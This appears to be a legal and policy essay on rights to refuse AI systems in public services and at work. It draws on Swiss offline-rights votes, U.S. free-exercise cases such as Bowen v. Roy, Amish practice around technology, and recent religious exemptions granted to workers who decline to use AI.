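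Geneva's offline right means that the canton can never make its services entirely digital, according to Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right*. Geneva already had a directive requiring public services to be available both online and offline, so the vote partly wrote existing practice into the constitution. Every resident has the right and needs no reason to use it, so it would cover someone like Thoreau, whose objections *Yoder* described as philosophical rather than religious.

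Neuchâtel followed in November 2024, when voters approved a right to digital integrity by 40,817 to 3,789 on a turnout of about 29% (The Swiss Times, *Neuchâtel enshrines the right to digital integrity*, 2024). Supporters wanted the state to keep offering a human contact person in the administration (The Swiss Times, *Neuchâtel votes on the right to digital integrity*). This is close to a right to a human alternative, at least for people who deal with the administration in person.

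A right to an offline life protects the way a person reaches the state, but it probably does not limit the tools officials use afterward. A Genevan who hands a paper form to a clerk has avoided the internet, but the clerk may type her answers into a program that scores them. Alexander Barclay, the canton's delegate for digital policy, expects judges to work out the scope of digital integrity over time, so a court might read it more broadly.

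In Zurich, the Pirate Party, a small party that campaigns on digital rights, tried to close that gap with a proposal that included a right "not to be judged by a machine" and a right not to be tracked or analyzed. The proposal would have covered fraud scores and perhaps street cameras. The cantonal parliament opposed it by 170 votes to 5 and offered a milder alternative, which it backed by 100 to 75. The cantonal government rejected both, according to the University of Fribourg's *Kantonale Volksabstimmungen vom 30. November 2025* (2025). It had warned that running parallel services would be expensive.

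Zurich's voters rejected both proposals on November 30, 2025. About 25% supported the Pirate Party's version, and about 55% voted against the milder one, according to Immo-Invest's *Zurich readjusts housing and transport policy*. The three cantons differ in other ways, and nearly all the parties in Geneva and Neuchâtel were in favor. Still, the results suggest that voters are much more willing to support a promise to keep the counter open than a limit on how officials process information.

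Elsewhere the idea has mostly remained a campaign. Strasbourg's city council passed a motion modeled on the Swiss examples in December 2024. Digitalcourage, a German group, collected about 40,000 signatures for a constitutional ban on disadvantaging people who use public services without a particular device or platform. In Belgium, the law professor Elise Degrave has argued for a constitutional right to remain offline. The Swiss federal parliament rejected a national version in 2023, which one member called "more symbolic than useful".

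### Leaving a bad system or fixing it

Some critics of compulsory AI think that a general opt-out would be a mistake even if it were cheap. They argue that if a system is bad, the people who notice will leave, and the system will go on mistreating everyone else.

The economist Albert Hirschman described this mechanism in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that Nigeria's railways kept performing poorly, even though shippers could turn to trucks, because the customers most likely to complain had left. The managers then received fewer complaints and had little reason to improve. He thought something similar could happen to public schools when the parents who care most about quality move their children to private ones.

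The same could happen with an AI system in a welfare office. Suppose the software wrongly rejects one claim in 20. A retired lawyer who hears about this asks for a clerk. A man who reads poorly and has never heard of the opt-out stays with the software and loses his benefit. The lawyer would have written to the newspaper if she had been forced to use the software too. On this view, the office should fix the software for everyone or stop using it.

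American policy has moved toward fixing faulty AI systems. Both OMB memos required agencies to test AI systems that seriously affect people, monitor them, and stop using any that failed to meet the minimum safeguards. In 2025 OMB kept that duty but removed individuals' ability to opt out. The EU's AI Act goes further by banning a few uses that lawmakers considered unacceptable. For instance, it bans most AI systems that infer pupils' emotions at school, so families don't have to object to them.

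Hirschman thought that being able to leave can strengthen a complaint, because an organization may listen more closely to people who can go elsewhere. A human alternative can also help expose a bad system. If clerks approve many claims that the software would have rejected, their office has reason to investigate. Fixing the system also takes time, and a claimant whose rent is due on Friday can't wait for an audit.

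Fixing the system's errors also doesn't help people who object to the machine itself. The woman whose parents lived under the secret police would refuse a face scan that never made a mistake, perhaps even more firmly. Banning the scan for everyone would satisfy her, but it would also take the service away from a claimant who uses a wheelchair and would rather not travel to the office. If people object on grounds of conscience and the system otherwise works, letting everyone choose serves all of them better than a ban.

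The argument for acting on everyone's behalf is strongest when people can't tell that a system is judging them. Dutch authorities used a program called SyRI, which combined data from different agencies to identify people at higher risk of committing welfare or tax fraud. People did not have to interact with it, and the authorities did not routinely tell them that they had been flagged. An opt-out would have been useless to people who didn't know about the program, and those committing fraud would have had the most reason to use it. Campaign groups sued instead, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The ruling also protected people who had never heard of the program.

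## Does automated processing inside a welfare office burden anyone's religion?

The Dutch court ruled against SyRI on privacy grounds. An American who objected to such a program on religious grounds would first have to show a burden on her religious practice, and she would probably fail. American courts look for something the state requires a believer to do or penalizes her for doing. They have rarely treated officials' use of their own records as a burden, even if it appalls the believer.

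Benefit offices now automate both what claimants do and what officials do. Many state unemployment agencies check identities through ID.me, a private company. The claimant photographs her identity card and her face, and software compares the two. She can usually choose a video call with an employee instead. In 2025 the Social Security Administration expanded its use of an AI agent on its national telephone line, so callers explain what they need to a machine before they reach a person.

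The agency also automated a fraud check that callers could not see. In April 2025 it announced that software would look for anomalies in the accounts of people who claimed benefits by phone. Anyone it flagged would have to prove her identity in person before the claim could go ahead. The agency scaled the check back within weeks, after finding very little fraud. A believer had no way to refuse this check because it ran without her participation, whereas she could refuse to show her face to a camera or talk to an AI agent, though she might lose her benefits.

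### Little Bird of the Snow

The leading case concerns a Social Security number rather than an AI system, but the father's objection would sound familiar today. Stephen Roy and Karen Miller were living on welfare in Pennsylvania in 1982 when officials told Roy that he had not supplied a number for their younger daughter, Little Bird of the Snow. Roy, whom the courts accepted as an Abenaki Indian, refused to provide one. After talking with an Abenaki chief, he had come to believe that technology was "robbing the spirit of man." He wanted to keep his daughter's spirit unique so that she could attain greater spiritual power, and he feared that a unique number, which others would use in ways she could not control, would rob her of her spirit.

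In *Roy v. Cohen*, Judge Muir (1984) found that Roy sincerely held these beliefs. Roy saw three parts to a "great evil" described in Native American legend: the widespread use of computers, people's casual acceptance of it, and the spread of computerized weapons, which made killing a "sterile" act. Roy offered to help find an alternative to the number, but the welfare department refused to consider one. It cut off the girl's medical assistance and reduced the family's cash payments.

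During the trial, Muir suggested an alternative number derived from the sounds of the girl's name. Roy saw "a lot of good" in the idea but turned it down because the new number would still uniquely identify her.

On the last day of trial, a federal official checked the records and found that Little Bird of the Snow already had a Social Security number. Her mother had signed the application at the hospital without Roy's knowledge. The government's lawyers suggested that nothing was left to decide, since by Roy's own account the damage was done. Roy returned to the stand and said that only the use of the number would rob her spirit, and that nobody had used it yet. Muir accepted this and permanently barred the federal government from using the number. He also barred officials from withholding the girl's benefits before her sixteenth birthday over her parents' refusal to supply it.

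### What the justices decided, and what five of them would have decided

In *Bowen v. Roy* (1986), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected an order barring the government from using a Social Security number for Roy's daughter. Chief Justice Burger, who had written *Yoder* 14 years earlier, reasoned that the Free Exercise Clause limits what government may do to a person but does not let that person dictate the government's internal procedures. Roy could no more stop officials from using the number, Burger wrote, than he could object to "the size or color of the Government's filing cabinets." Their use of it did not restrict what Roy believed or did. Burger held that the Constitution distinguishes between a person's own conduct and the government's, even though Roy's religion might not.

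Justice Harry Blackmun saw some appeal in the opposing argument that, if applying for benefits would cause the government to use the number, Roy had to choose between his daughter's material needs and her spirit. Roy faced the same choice when officials told him to write the number on a form. Blackmun decided that the argument stretched the Free Exercise Clause too far, and he joined the majority. But it is still the best argument for anyone who objects to a hidden AI system, because applying for benefits sets that system going too.

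The other question was whether Roy had to supply the number himself. Burger thought so, but only Lewis Powell and William Rehnquist agreed with him. Burger pointed out that Wisconsin had threatened the Amish with criminal punishment, whereas Roy wanted a benefit without meeting one of its conditions. He wrote that the test from *Yoder* was "not appropriate in this setting", where programs served many millions of people. In his view, the government needed only a reasonable means of promoting a legitimate interest, such as preventing fraud.

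Five justices would have excused Roy from supplying the number. Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, applied the strict test. She agreed that preventing welfare fraud was a compelling aim, but Muir had found that officials could still check the girl against other records, with more difficulty, by using her full name, date of birth and parents' names. O'Connor also expected few people to ask for the exemption, since Muir knew of only four similar cases, and she thought people committing fraud were unlikely to draw attention to themselves by claiming it. Blackmun and Byron White agreed with her on this question. White was also the only justice to side with Roy on the government's own use of the number.

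Roy still did not get a ruling that he could withhold the number. Because the government now had it and was free to use it, Blackmun voted to send the case back for the trial court to determine whether any dispute remained. The ninth justice, John Paul Stevens, thought the Court should not address the question. The count is still encouraging for objectors to AI, because a majority believed that the strict test could protect someone who refused a condition attached to welfare.

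The family settled in February 1987. Officials agreed to remove the number from their records, although eight justices had said the Constitution did not entitle Roy to this. They also agreed to pay $18,000 to the family's lawyers, about $1,500 of which was for withheld benefits. Little Bird of the Snow, by then six, would receive welfare without a number. These terms come from an Associated Press report reproduced in *Stephen Roy was an Abenaki (?) in an Abenaki Nation of New Hampshire* (2020), a blog post that disputes Roy's ancestry.

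The five votes for O'Connor's position in *Roy* matter less now than they did in 1986, because four years later, in *Smith*, the Court adopted for most laws roughly the lenient test that only three justices had supported in *Roy*. A claimant who has to do something her religion forbids can still show a burden, but she usually needs more than the Free Exercise Clause, such as the federal statute RFRA, before a judge will examine the government's reasons closely.

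### A road, a mine and a DNA sample

Later courts applied the rule about internal procedures to much greater harms. The U.S. Supreme Court did so in *Lyng v. Northwest Indian Cemetery Protective Association* (1988), the road case that supported Justice Sotomayor's dissent in *Mahmoud*. The Forest Service wanted to pave a road through the Chimney Rock area of a national forest in California, where members of several tribes held rituals that depended on privacy and silence. The justices allowed it by five votes to three. According to Oyez, an archive of Supreme Court cases, they accepted that the project would severely harm the tribes' religious practice but held that the government was not coercing anyone to violate their beliefs. O'Connor wrote the opinion, and Brennan, Marshall and Blackmun, who had all sided with her over Roy's form, dissented. Congress later protected the area as wilderness,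 and the road was never built.

Under *Lyng*, people who object to AI can't establish a religious burden just by showing that a system's effects are serious. The justices in that case assumed that the government's actions could have devastating effects and still ruled for the government.

RFRA has not changed this, at least in the western states. Oak Flat, in Arizona, is sacred to Western Apaches, who hold ceremonies there that they say cannot take place anywhere else. In 2014 Congress ordered its transfer to a company planning a copper mine, which would eventually leave a crater nearly two miles wide. Apache Stronghold sued. *Apache Stronghold v. United States*, by the group's lawyers at Becket, argues that minority faiths are especially vulnerable whether government targets them directly or affects them indirectly. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in March 2024 by six votes to five,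 holding that *Lyng* also limits what counts as a substantial burden under RFRA. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2025. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Thomas, called the refusal "a grievous mistake".

*Free Exercise Claims Over Indigenous Sacred Sites*, a note in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues that *Lyng* set an impossibly high standard. The argument is persuasive for claims about land, because if a ceremony can take place only at Oak Flat, digging up Oak Flat stops it more surely than a fine would. It is much weaker when someone objects to a fraud score, because the score usually leaves her as free to pray, fast and worship as she was before.

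*Kaemmerling v. Lappin* (2008) is closer to AI because it concerns what government may learn from a person's body. Russell Kaemmerling, a federal prisoner, believed that collecting and keeping his DNA information was "tantamount to laying the foundation for the rise of the anti-Christ" (quoted in Syfert's *Kaemmerling v. Lappin*, a citation index). He sued under RFRA, and a three-judge panel that included the future Justice Kavanaugh ruled against him in an opinion by Chief Judge Sentelle (2008). Kaemmerling objected only to what the government did with his sample afterward, not to giving it. The judges reasoned that the government's analysis of the sample involved "no action or forbearance on his part" (quoted in WWRN's *Court*, a news report on the ruling).

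A year earlier, a man named Zimmerman had more success in the Ninth Circuit. He too faced a federal demand for his DNA, but he objected to giving blood, which he said his religion forbade, rather than to the laboratory analysis that Kaemmerling opposed. Prison Legal News' *Ninth Circuit Reverses Denial of RFRA DNA Challenge* reports that the judges told the trial court to reconsider his claim and decide, among other things, whether giving a sample would substantially burden his religion.

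Courts still rely on that distinction. The D.C. Circuit (2024) cited *Kaemmerling* when it upheld the dismissal of another RFRA claim because the plaintiff had not alleged a substantial burden on his religious exercise.

### When a benefit depends on an act

The law gives more protection to a believer who has to do something to receive a benefit. Adell Sherbert, a Seventh-day Adventist, lost her job at a South Carolina textile mill because she would not work on Saturday, her Sabbath. The state then denied her unemployment benefits for turning down suitable work. In *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the state was making her choose between her religion and her benefits, which put the same kind of pressure on her as a fine for Saturday worship. O'Connor relied on *Sherbert* in Roy's case, arguing that government must respect religious freedom when it provides benefits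 as well as when it imposes penalties.

In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the Court added that believers may decide for themselves what their religion forbids. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, quit a factory job when his employer moved him to a department that made turrets for tanks. He had been willing to make steel that might end up in weapons, and another Witness at the factory saw nothing wrong with working on turrets. The justices ruled for him anyway, because they did not think it was their place to call the line he drew unreasonable.

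A New York appeals court showed less respect for a family's beliefs in *Buchanan v. Wing* (1997). The state required welfare recipients to have their fingerprints digitally imaged so that software could catch people claiming twice. The Buchanans refused because they associated the procedure with the mark of the beast, which the Book of Revelation warns people not to accept. The court upheld the loss of their benefits because they had not proved that the machine would physically mark them. After *Thomas*, it should have asked instead whether they sincerely believed that their religion forbade the procedure.

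Still, *Buchanan* is a useful warning to anyone who objects to a face scan. If a claimant says that the scan will mark her, the office can have a technician explain that it only takes a picture. That explanation would not address an objection that her religion forbids her to present her face to a machine.

An agency can sometimes remove a religious burden without giving up its system. In 2012 a school district in San Antonio, Texas, issued badges with radio chips at two schools to locate pupils in the building and count them as present. A sophomore known in court papers as A.H. refused to wear hers, citing the mark of the beast. The district offered her a badge without the chip, but her father rejected it because she would still appear to support the program.

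In January 2013, in *A.H. v. Northside*, a federal judge refused to order the district to let a student attend her specialized school without the badge. He found that the chipless version met her religious objection and that her remaining objection was secular. It is doubtful that the remaining objection was secular, since a believer may think it a sin to appear to endorse something evil. The finding about the chipless badge matters more to benefit offices. Having a clerk check an objector's passport is a much similar accommodation, because the objector does not have to use the scanner and it keeps working for everyone else.

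### A face scan, a chatbot and a fraud score

A compulsory face scan burdens a claimant whose religion forbids her to submit to one. She must accept the scan or lose her benefits, much as Sherbert had to accept Saturday work or lose hers. Offering a video call with an employee instead would probably remove the burden, unless her religion also forbade video.

The office could also get around her objection by no longer asking for a selfie and instead comparing her driver's license photograph with other pictures in government databases. She would like this much less, but she would no longer have to do anything, so under *Roy* the office would no longer be burdening her religion. The government's lawyers described something similar in Roy's case. They said the Social Security Administration assigned numbers to people who needed one but declined to apply, and that its staff could sign the application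 for someone who refused on religious grounds.

This solves the problem for a person who objects only to taking part, but it didn't help Roy, who objected to the number itself. It also gives an agency that wants to avoid religious claims a reason to process people without their cooperation, and perhaps without their knowledge. That is undesirable because a claimant who never learns about a system can't contest its mistakes either.

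A compulsory chatbot also requires a person to act. An unemployment office might make claimants answer an AI agent's questions every week. For a woman whose faith forbids her to converse with a machine that imitates a person, replying would be as much a religious problem as filling in the number was for Roy. The office could solve it by having an employee ask her the questions and type in her answers. She would then have no further claim under *Roy*, even if software processed what the employee had typed. Most people who dislike telephone bots could not make her claim, because their objection, however justified, is not religious.

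The fraud score is the hardest of the three to challenge. The claimant fills in an ordinary form, and the program ranks it against thousands of others. Her position closely resembles Kaemmerling's because the government already has the information and she plays no part in the analysis. She could use Blackmun's argument that she cannot apply for help without triggering the score, but Blackmun himself rejected it, and no majority of the Supreme Court has accepted it since.

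A high score may lead the agency to demand something of the person scored, but the demand won't necessarily offend her religion. In 2025, for example, the Social Security Administration required callers it had flagged to visit an office and prove their identity. Someone who objects to dealing with machines might have preferred an office visit from the start.

### More than a filing cabinet

An obvious objection to applying *Roy* to a fraud score is that a scoring program judges whether a claimant is likely to be cheating, while a filing cabinet only holds her papers. Unlike the color of a cabinet, the score could cost her a month's rent. She might also believe that only God or another human being may judge a person, and the program would violate that belief in a way no cabinet could.

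Burger's comparison was unfair even to Roy. Burger himself explained that officials used Social Security numbers to match records. In one investigation, Project Match, they compared federal employees' files with welfare files from 26 states and identified 9,000 people as receiving duplicate payments. Computers were already using the numbers to pick people out for suspicion, so Roy had reason to fear what they would do with them.

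But the same history weakens the objection to fraud scores. O'Connor also described this matching in her opinion, and she still agreed that Roy could not stop the government from using the number. The justices knew the number was part of a system for detecting fraud. They asked what Roy himself had to do or give up, and a more sophisticated system doesn't change the answer.

Human investigators judge claimants too, and nobody has a constitutional right to an investigator who suits her faith. If a claimant could reject a program because her religion forbids machines to judge her, another could reject a caseworker on religious grounds for being a woman or an unbeliever. The office would have to assign staff according to each claimant's beliefs. The best reason to keep Burger's rule is that it prevents this.

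The power of these programs is a good reason to regulate them, but legislatures can do that without asking what anyone believes. Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974 largely because of concern about "the impact of computer data banks on individual privacy", as a federal court noted in *LWV decision* (2026). The act limits what federal agencies may do with personal records. Roy could not obtain such limits through the Free Exercise Clause. One section, quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Social Security Number Usage*, forbids federal, state and local agencies to deny someone a benefit for refusing to disclose a Social Security number. It makes an exception for disclosures that a federal statute requires, as the welfare statutes did in Roy's case. A legislature could write a similar protection for people who refuse a face scan, with fewer exceptions.

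A religious claim against a fraud score is much stronger if the program counts a person's religious practice against her. Suppose it treats a claimant with no phone number, email address or online history as a likely impostor, because invented people often have none. A woman whose church forbids phones and computers gets a high score, and the office withholds her benefits for six weeks while it investigates. Although nobody told her to use a computer, the office would have paid her on time if she had broken her church's rules, which puts her close to Sherbert's position.

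Her complaint would be that the state had withheld her income because of how she practices her religion, so she would not need to claim any say over the office's internal procedures. She would have to prove that the missing phone number raised her score, though, and only the office may have that evidence.

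## Must the objection belong to a religious community?

Since *Yoder*, the Supreme Court has held that a religious objector does not need the backing of a church. Chief Justice Burger wrote the first opinion that pointed that way, although belonging to a community had seemed important in his *Yoder* opinion. The Amish fathers won partly because scholars could describe almost three centuries of shared practice, and Burger contrasted them with Thoreau, who had withdrawn from society on his own. A woman whose church forbids phones and computers can bring her minister to court to explain the rule, while a man who reached the same conviction by reading the Bible alone has only his own word.

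### Tank turrets and a Sunday shift

Eddie Thomas, the Jehovah's Witness who refused to make tank turrets, did not explain his beliefs very well. He had no lawyer at his hearing and was "struggling" with the question. A fellow Witness had told him that the work was not "unscriptural". Indiana's highest court ruled 3–2 that he had made a "personal philosophical choice rather than a religious choice", which is close to what Burger had written about Thoreau.

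In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Review Board of the Indiana Employment Security Division* (1981), Burger disagreed with the Indiana judges, writing that members of the same faith often differ and that judges are badly placed to decide which of them has understood it correctly. The Free Exercise Clause also protects beliefs that other members of a sect don't share. A court should ask only whether Thomas quit because of "an honest conviction" that his religion forbade the work. Burger left room to reject a claim that was bizarre and clearly nonreligious in motive, but he did not think Thomas's was one.

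Thomas belonged to a denomination, but William Frazee called himself a Christian without claiming to belong to any church. In 1984 he turned down a temporary retail job in Illinois because it required him to work on Sunday, and the state refused him unemployment benefits. Officials said a religious refusal had to rest on the tenets of some church. A state appeals court accepted that Frazee was sincere but warned that "chaos would result" if all Americans stopped working on Sundays.

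In *Frazee v. Illinois Department of Employment Security* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for William Frazee, who had refused to work on Sundays. Justice White, who had written separately in *Yoder*, pointed out that none of the earlier benefit cases had depended on the claimant belonging to a sect. He also doubted that Frazee's victory would lead large numbers of people to refuse Sunday work. Two years earlier, the Court had ruled for a Florida woman who adopted her Sabbath only after taking her job. That ruling helps people who object to AI, since many will have formed their objection recently.

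These cases establish whose beliefs can support a Free Exercise claim, but not how strong a reason the state needs to override them. A man with a private religious conviction against face scans can bring such a claim, but he may still lose under *Smith* if the scan requirement is neutral and generally applicable.

### What a community can still add

*Thomas* and *Frazee* are in tension with what Burger wrote about Thoreau, but they don't quite contradict it, because Thoreau's reasons were secular and Frazee's were religious. The later cases removed the suggestion that a belief is more likely to count as religious if an organized group shares it.

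The Amish community also mattered in *Yoder* for reasons that *Thomas* and *Frazee* did not address. Hostetler testified that high school would destroy it. Frazee could not have made a similar claim about Sunday work, because he had no such community. He also had no long-established alternative to offer, whereas the Amish had their training on the farm.

A community-based claim is therefore still possible as a claim about harm to the community's way of life. Suppose a rural public school with mostly Amish pupils gives every child an AI tutor. One family might say that its religion forbids the tutor, and that claim needs only one sincere family. The church might add that children who take every question to a machine will stop asking their parents and neighbors, and that its way of life won't last another generation. It would need evidence about many people over many years to show that.

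Parents may have less to prove since *Mahmoud*, in which the Montgomery County parents won without showing that the storybooks threatened the survival of their faiths. A shared practice is still useful evidence. White acknowledged in *Frazee* that belonging to a denomination with a specific rule would make a sincere belief easier to identify.

### How Amish churches decide about a device

The Amish case against AI is more complicated than people who know them mainly for their buggies might expect, because of how the Amish deal with machines.

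The Ordnung, the Amish church rules, differs from one local church district to the next and is usually unwritten. According to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*, members promise to obey it at baptism and affirm it twice a year before communion. Leaders update it as new issues arise, usually with input from members, and disagreements over details can become contentious. Old Order churches forbid members from owning cars, televisions or personal computers and from taking electricity from public power lines.

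Many of these rules restrict ownership but allow some use. Nolt (2015), in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, gives the example of a store owner who leases a building with electric lights but would not install them at home. Similarly, an Amish man may hire a driver who isn't Amish. Nolt finds a consistent purpose in this, though outsiders may see it as hypocrisy. Amish churches fear that technology makes people independent of one another, and a man who has to ask for a ride still depends on somebody else. Amish America's *Do Amish use technology?* explains that owning a device also makes it easy to use all the time.

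The Amish sometimes redesign the device. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Lindsay Ems, a media scholar who spent three years studying Amish communities, describes a "black-box phone." About 100 construction crews left one settlement every day and needed to make calls, but several ministers worried that private text messages would encourage affairs and that smartphones would bring pornography. The settlement's solution was a landline phone connected to the cellular network and powered from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It can't send texts or go online, and it is deliberately awkward to carry. The crew shares it, and everyone nearby can hear the conversation.

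Church members don't always follow the rules. Ems repeatedly met people who owned a cell phone although their church had a rule against it, and one minister she knew had a smartphone and a Facebook account. Ems sees this as part of a constant negotiation between members and leaders over proper use, rather than as cheating. She says much of what they work out never enters the Ordnung.

### The minister's Valentine

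Some Amish people already use AI. For *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), the journalist Erik German visited Holmes County, Ohio, which has the country's highest concentration of Amish people. His host, Daniel Wengerd, is an Old Order minister whose church bans smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, e-bikes and filtered internet access. Wengerd had used a chatbot to help write his wife a Valentine, and she noticed because the phrasing was too eloquent. About 2,600 Amish churches across the country make their own decisions about technology, so his church's choices don't bind the others.

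When Lewis Wengerd, 21, whose church bans smartphones, needed to research an excavating machine, he called ChatGPT's toll-free number on his flip phone, according to Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*. Harrison Dupré reports in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* that the people German interviewed use AI almost entirely at work. Ian Wengerd, who runs a metal-fabrication company with about 30 employees, said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. His cousin John, 19, was glad he couldn't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions, and at home he rides a horse or feeds the chickens.

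The historian Marcus Yoder estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County are online and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of around 40,000, that would be fewer than 2,000 people. No Amish church is known to have adopted a rule on AI, and Amish America describes AI as the latest technology the Amish will have to figure out.

### Proving a rule that is still being worked out

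A lawyer defending a compulsory AI tutor would want to ask Daniel Wengerd why a minister can ask a chatbot for a love letter but a pupil can't ask one about fractions.

An Amish family could reasonably answer that a church can let adults use a tool at work while keeping it from children, whose habits are still forming. Burger accepted a similarly fine distinction from Thomas, who would make steel but not turrets. That answer should be enough to defend the family's sincerity, at least if its church treats children and adults differently.

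It would be much harder to prove that the tutor endangers the community. Hostetler could draw on generations of Amish history, but nobody has yet watched an Amish community raise even one generation of children with AI tutors. The state could cite articles about Amish businessmen who like ChatGPT, and the experts would have to explain why a different use of the same technology is a threat. Witnesses from a strict church in another county might not help, since the family didn't promise to keep that church's Ordnung.

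An Amish church might do better to argue that its settled practice is its way of deciding whether to accept a technology. It considers machines slowly, one at a time, and looks for a form that its members can live with. If a school gives every child an AI tutor, the state has made the decision before the church could. On this argument, the church's lack of a settled rule on AI is part of the injury. The argument is good but apparently untested, and a judge might reply that almost any new law takes effect before some group has finished discussing the subject.

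The distinction the Amish draw between ownership and use also suggests which public systems would trouble them most. A claimant might use a state-owned chatbot at a benefits office twice a year, much as she might hire a driver. Having a school laptop that brings an AI tutor into the house every evening is closer to owning a car.

### What the Pope wrote

Catholics have a written teaching on AI, but it contains no ban. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on church teaching, to AI. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, dated May 15, 2026, he warns that AI could deepen inequality and defends the dignity of human work. He wants AI to support human judgment without displacing it, according to *AI and the Workplace* (Sargeant, Tapuro and VanFleteren, 2026). He repeatedly compares AI to the Tower of Babel, according to Law360's *Handling Religious Objections to AI Use*. But he also calls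 it "a valuable tool that requires vigilance", as quoted in *As bosses push workers to use AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

Pope Leo does not tell Catholics to avoid AI. Mollman reports that Michael Naughton, who runs a Catholic studies center at the University of St. Thomas, said a worker who took the Pope's remarks to mean "I don't have to use it" was "probably going down the wrong alley".

Under *Thomas*, a Catholic could object to an AI system because reading Leo's encyclical had convinced her it was a sin to let a machine do her thinking, whether or not Leo agreed. If the law required a church rule, the state could defeat her objection by producing the encyclical. Sargeant and colleagues, who advise employers, caution them against denying such a request on the grounds that the encyclical doesn't support it.

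A strict community test would currently protect very few people. Lawyers who spoke to HR Dive (2026), a trade publication, could not name any mainstream religious text or organization that prohibits AI altogether. The test might cover members of small groups that reject computers in general.

### Two workers who declined

The first people known to have won religious exemptions from AI at work relied on their own convictions rather than a church ban. Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina, belongs to Unitarian Universalism, a liberal religion with no fixed creed. In April 2026 she told her employer, a large tech-entertainment company, that using AI conflicted with her religious beliefs because of its environmental and ethical problems. Gizmodo's *The Pope's AI Warning Could Help Workers Seek Religious Exemptions* reports that the company exempted her in May, before the encyclical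 appeared. She now writes and reviews her code by hand.

Maus's example encouraged David Durman, the humanist research administrator whom the University of Kentucky excused in September. Durman had read parts of the encyclical, but told Osmonbekov that it hadn't necessarily influenced his request. He has been a humanist for about 30 years, since reading David Hume and the Stoics as a teenager. He objected to handing decisions over to a machine, and also cited AI's effects on jobs, the environment and human creativity. Before approving the request, the university met with him and his lawyer to discuss whether his views were sincere.

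Both exemptions concern employment, where Title VII requires employers to accommodate a worker's religion unless doing so would cause undue hardship. Many courts had let employers refuse any accommodation that would cost them more than a trifle. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), a case about a mail carrier who would not work on Sundays, the Supreme Court made undue hardship much harder to prove by holding that an employer must show "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business."

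AI could eventually make those costs easier to show. Evan Peña, an employment lawyer, gave HR Dive the example of two customer service workers. One uses AI and completes 40 requests a day, while the other has a religious exemption and completes three. The employer could reasonably ask whether the second worker is still doing the job. Michael Steinberg, another employment lawyer, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026) that an accommodation that is reasonable today may not be in a year. The University of Kentucky has also said it may review accommodations as technology and jobs change.

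### The coal miner and the hand scanner

The workplace precedent closest to a face scan is *EEOC v. Consol Energy*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission brought on behalf of a West Virginia coal miner. In 2012 his employer began using a hand scanner to record when its miners came and went. The miner, an evangelical Christian, believed the scanner was connected with the mark of the beast and feared damnation if he used it. The company would not give him another way to record his hours, and he left his job.

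The company told the miner that he could scan his left hand, because Revelation associates the mark with the right, but this did not reassure him. A jury ruled for him in 2015, and he was due more than half a million dollars. The Fourth Circuit upheld the result in 2017, holding that an employer may not debate whether a worker's beliefs are theologically correct, according to Independent Tribune's *Pope Leo XIV Addresses AI*. The company could have let him record his hours another way, as it had with an earlier system.

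The miner won damages under Title VII, while the Buchanans, who had a similar fear of digital fingerprinting, lost their welfare benefits under a different body of law. An employer's duty to accommodate an objection is therefore weak evidence that a public service has the same duty.

*Groff* interprets only Title VII, which does not cover claimants or pupils. The University of Kentucky is a public institution, but it was acting as Durman's employer. An employer can also grant a request without believing that a court would require it, perhaps to keep a good engineer.

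Maus and Durman also do the work themselves, as the Amish did when they trained their own children. Maus writes the code that an AI system would have written, and Durman edits his own documents. A claimant who refuses a chatbot usually needs someone else to do the work, and the office has to pay that person.

### Old churches and their leaders

A community test may be unconstitutional if it favors some denominations over others. In *Larson v. Valente* (1982), the Supreme Court considered a Minnesota law that made charities register and report on their fundraising. The law exempted religious groups that raised more than half of their money from members, which suited established churches. The Unification Church, a new religion that raised much of its money from the public, did not qualify for the exemption. The Court applied strict scrutiny to this preference and ruled against Minnesota.

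Wisconsin made a related mistake in *Catholic Charities Bureau v. Wisconsin Labor & Industry Review Commission* (2025). The state exempted organizations that operated primarily for religious purposes from its unemployment tax, but its supreme court held that a Catholic charity did not qualify because it served people of every faith and did not try to convert them. Catholic teaching requires both practices, so Wisconsin was favoring religions that combine charity with preaching or reserve it for their own members. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the charity.

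Suppose a legislature excused people from AI tutors or face scans only if their church had an official rule against AI. Quakers, for example, generally leave a great deal to individual conscience, so a Quaker could be denied the exemption despite holding the same belief as firmly as a member of a church with such a rule. The state might respond that any church was free to adopt one, but after *Catholic Charities*, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny to the distinction. The law would be even harder to defend if it also set a minimum age for the church without the practical reason behind the Social Security cutoff date.

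*Yoder* tends to favor old religions, since a young church could not have matched the long history that Burger relied on. Using that history as evidence of how much harm a law would do is acceptable, but requiring it before a claim can qualify is much harder to defend, especially after *Frazee*.

A community test also gives religious leaders power over their members. An unemployment office might excuse an Amish carpenter from its AI job coach only if his bishop signs a certificate. If the church later excommunicated him in a quarrel over a cell phone, he would lose the exemption too, even if his beliefs had not changed. If the office instead treats everyone in the church as exempt, a member who wants to use the coach may not be offered it. Daniel Wengerd's use of a chatbot shows why officials should not assume they know what an Amish person would refuse. Each member should be able to choose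 whether to claim the exemption.

### Telling belief from dislike

Under an individual test, people may lie about their beliefs. Many people dislike AI for nonreligious reasons, and a religious claim may be their only way to avoid it. James Paul, an employment lawyer, told HR Dive that he used to hear about perhaps one religious objection a month. Since the pandemic, when workers sought exemptions from vaccination and masks, he has heard about two or three a day. Those figures cover religious objections of every kind.

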